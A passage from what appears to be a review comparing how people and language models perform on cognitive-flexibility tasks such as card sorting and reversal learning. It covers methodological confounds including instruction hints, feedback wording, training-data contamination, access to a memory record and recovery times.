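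Instructions can also give away much of what participants are supposed to work out. In the standard card-sorting test, nobody tells participants that the rule will change. Haznitrama and colleagues told theirs that it would change periodically, and in AutumnBench both people and models are told that one rule will change. Participants in some reversal studies get no warning, while those in others are told that reversals will happen but not when.

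Such a hint can have a large effect. In an 80/20 reversal task, each loss on the usual choice multiplies the odds of a reversal by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A person who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs five losses in a row before a reversal becomes more likely than not. If the instructions raise the starting odds to 1 to 50, three are enough. Tchanturia and colleagues suggest that hints may help explain why people with bulimia did worse than healthy people on the card test but not on the Brixton test, in which participants are told that the rule will change. However, the two tests also differ in other ways.

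The wording of feedback matters for the same reason. The students in the Centaur comparison saw "REPEAT" or "SWITCH" instead of "right" or "wrong", which told them what to do next as well as how they had done. Namazova and colleagues gave the language models the same words, so that comparison is fair, but the scores are hard to compare with those from the standard test.

Language models may also have been trained on descriptions of the card-sorting test. Hao and colleagues disguised it as a task about alien planets, replacing colour, shape and number with atmosphere, orbit and number of moons. As before, the models did well when they reasoned and badly when they answered directly, so they probably didn't depend on the familiar cards. But the disguised test kept the three-rule logic and the ten correct answers before each change, so a model that had learned the general strategy from descriptions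 of the original could still use it. Ye's test with interchangeable tools differs more from the original because the agent has to notice the change while doing other work.

Hao and colleagues also had the models play patients with impaired flexibility. Based on the resulting errors, they suggest that the models may have an architecture similar to the brain's. But the models could just as well have produced those errors by drawing on clinical descriptions of such patients.

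Language models usually have a complete record of their earlier moves, while people have to remember theirs. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore tested people with and without such a record, and the record raised their average card-sorting score from 0.782 to 0.838. The test version with the record is the fairer yardstick for a language model.

Finally, recovery times from these tasks don't apply to tasks that require new behaviour. After a reversal, a person only has to press the other button, which they already know how to do. When the key changed in NovGrid, the agent had to find and practise a new sequence of actions, so its 300,000 steps can't be compared with a person's two trials. The human figure is a better target for an agent that already has a good policy for each set of rules and only needs to choose between them.
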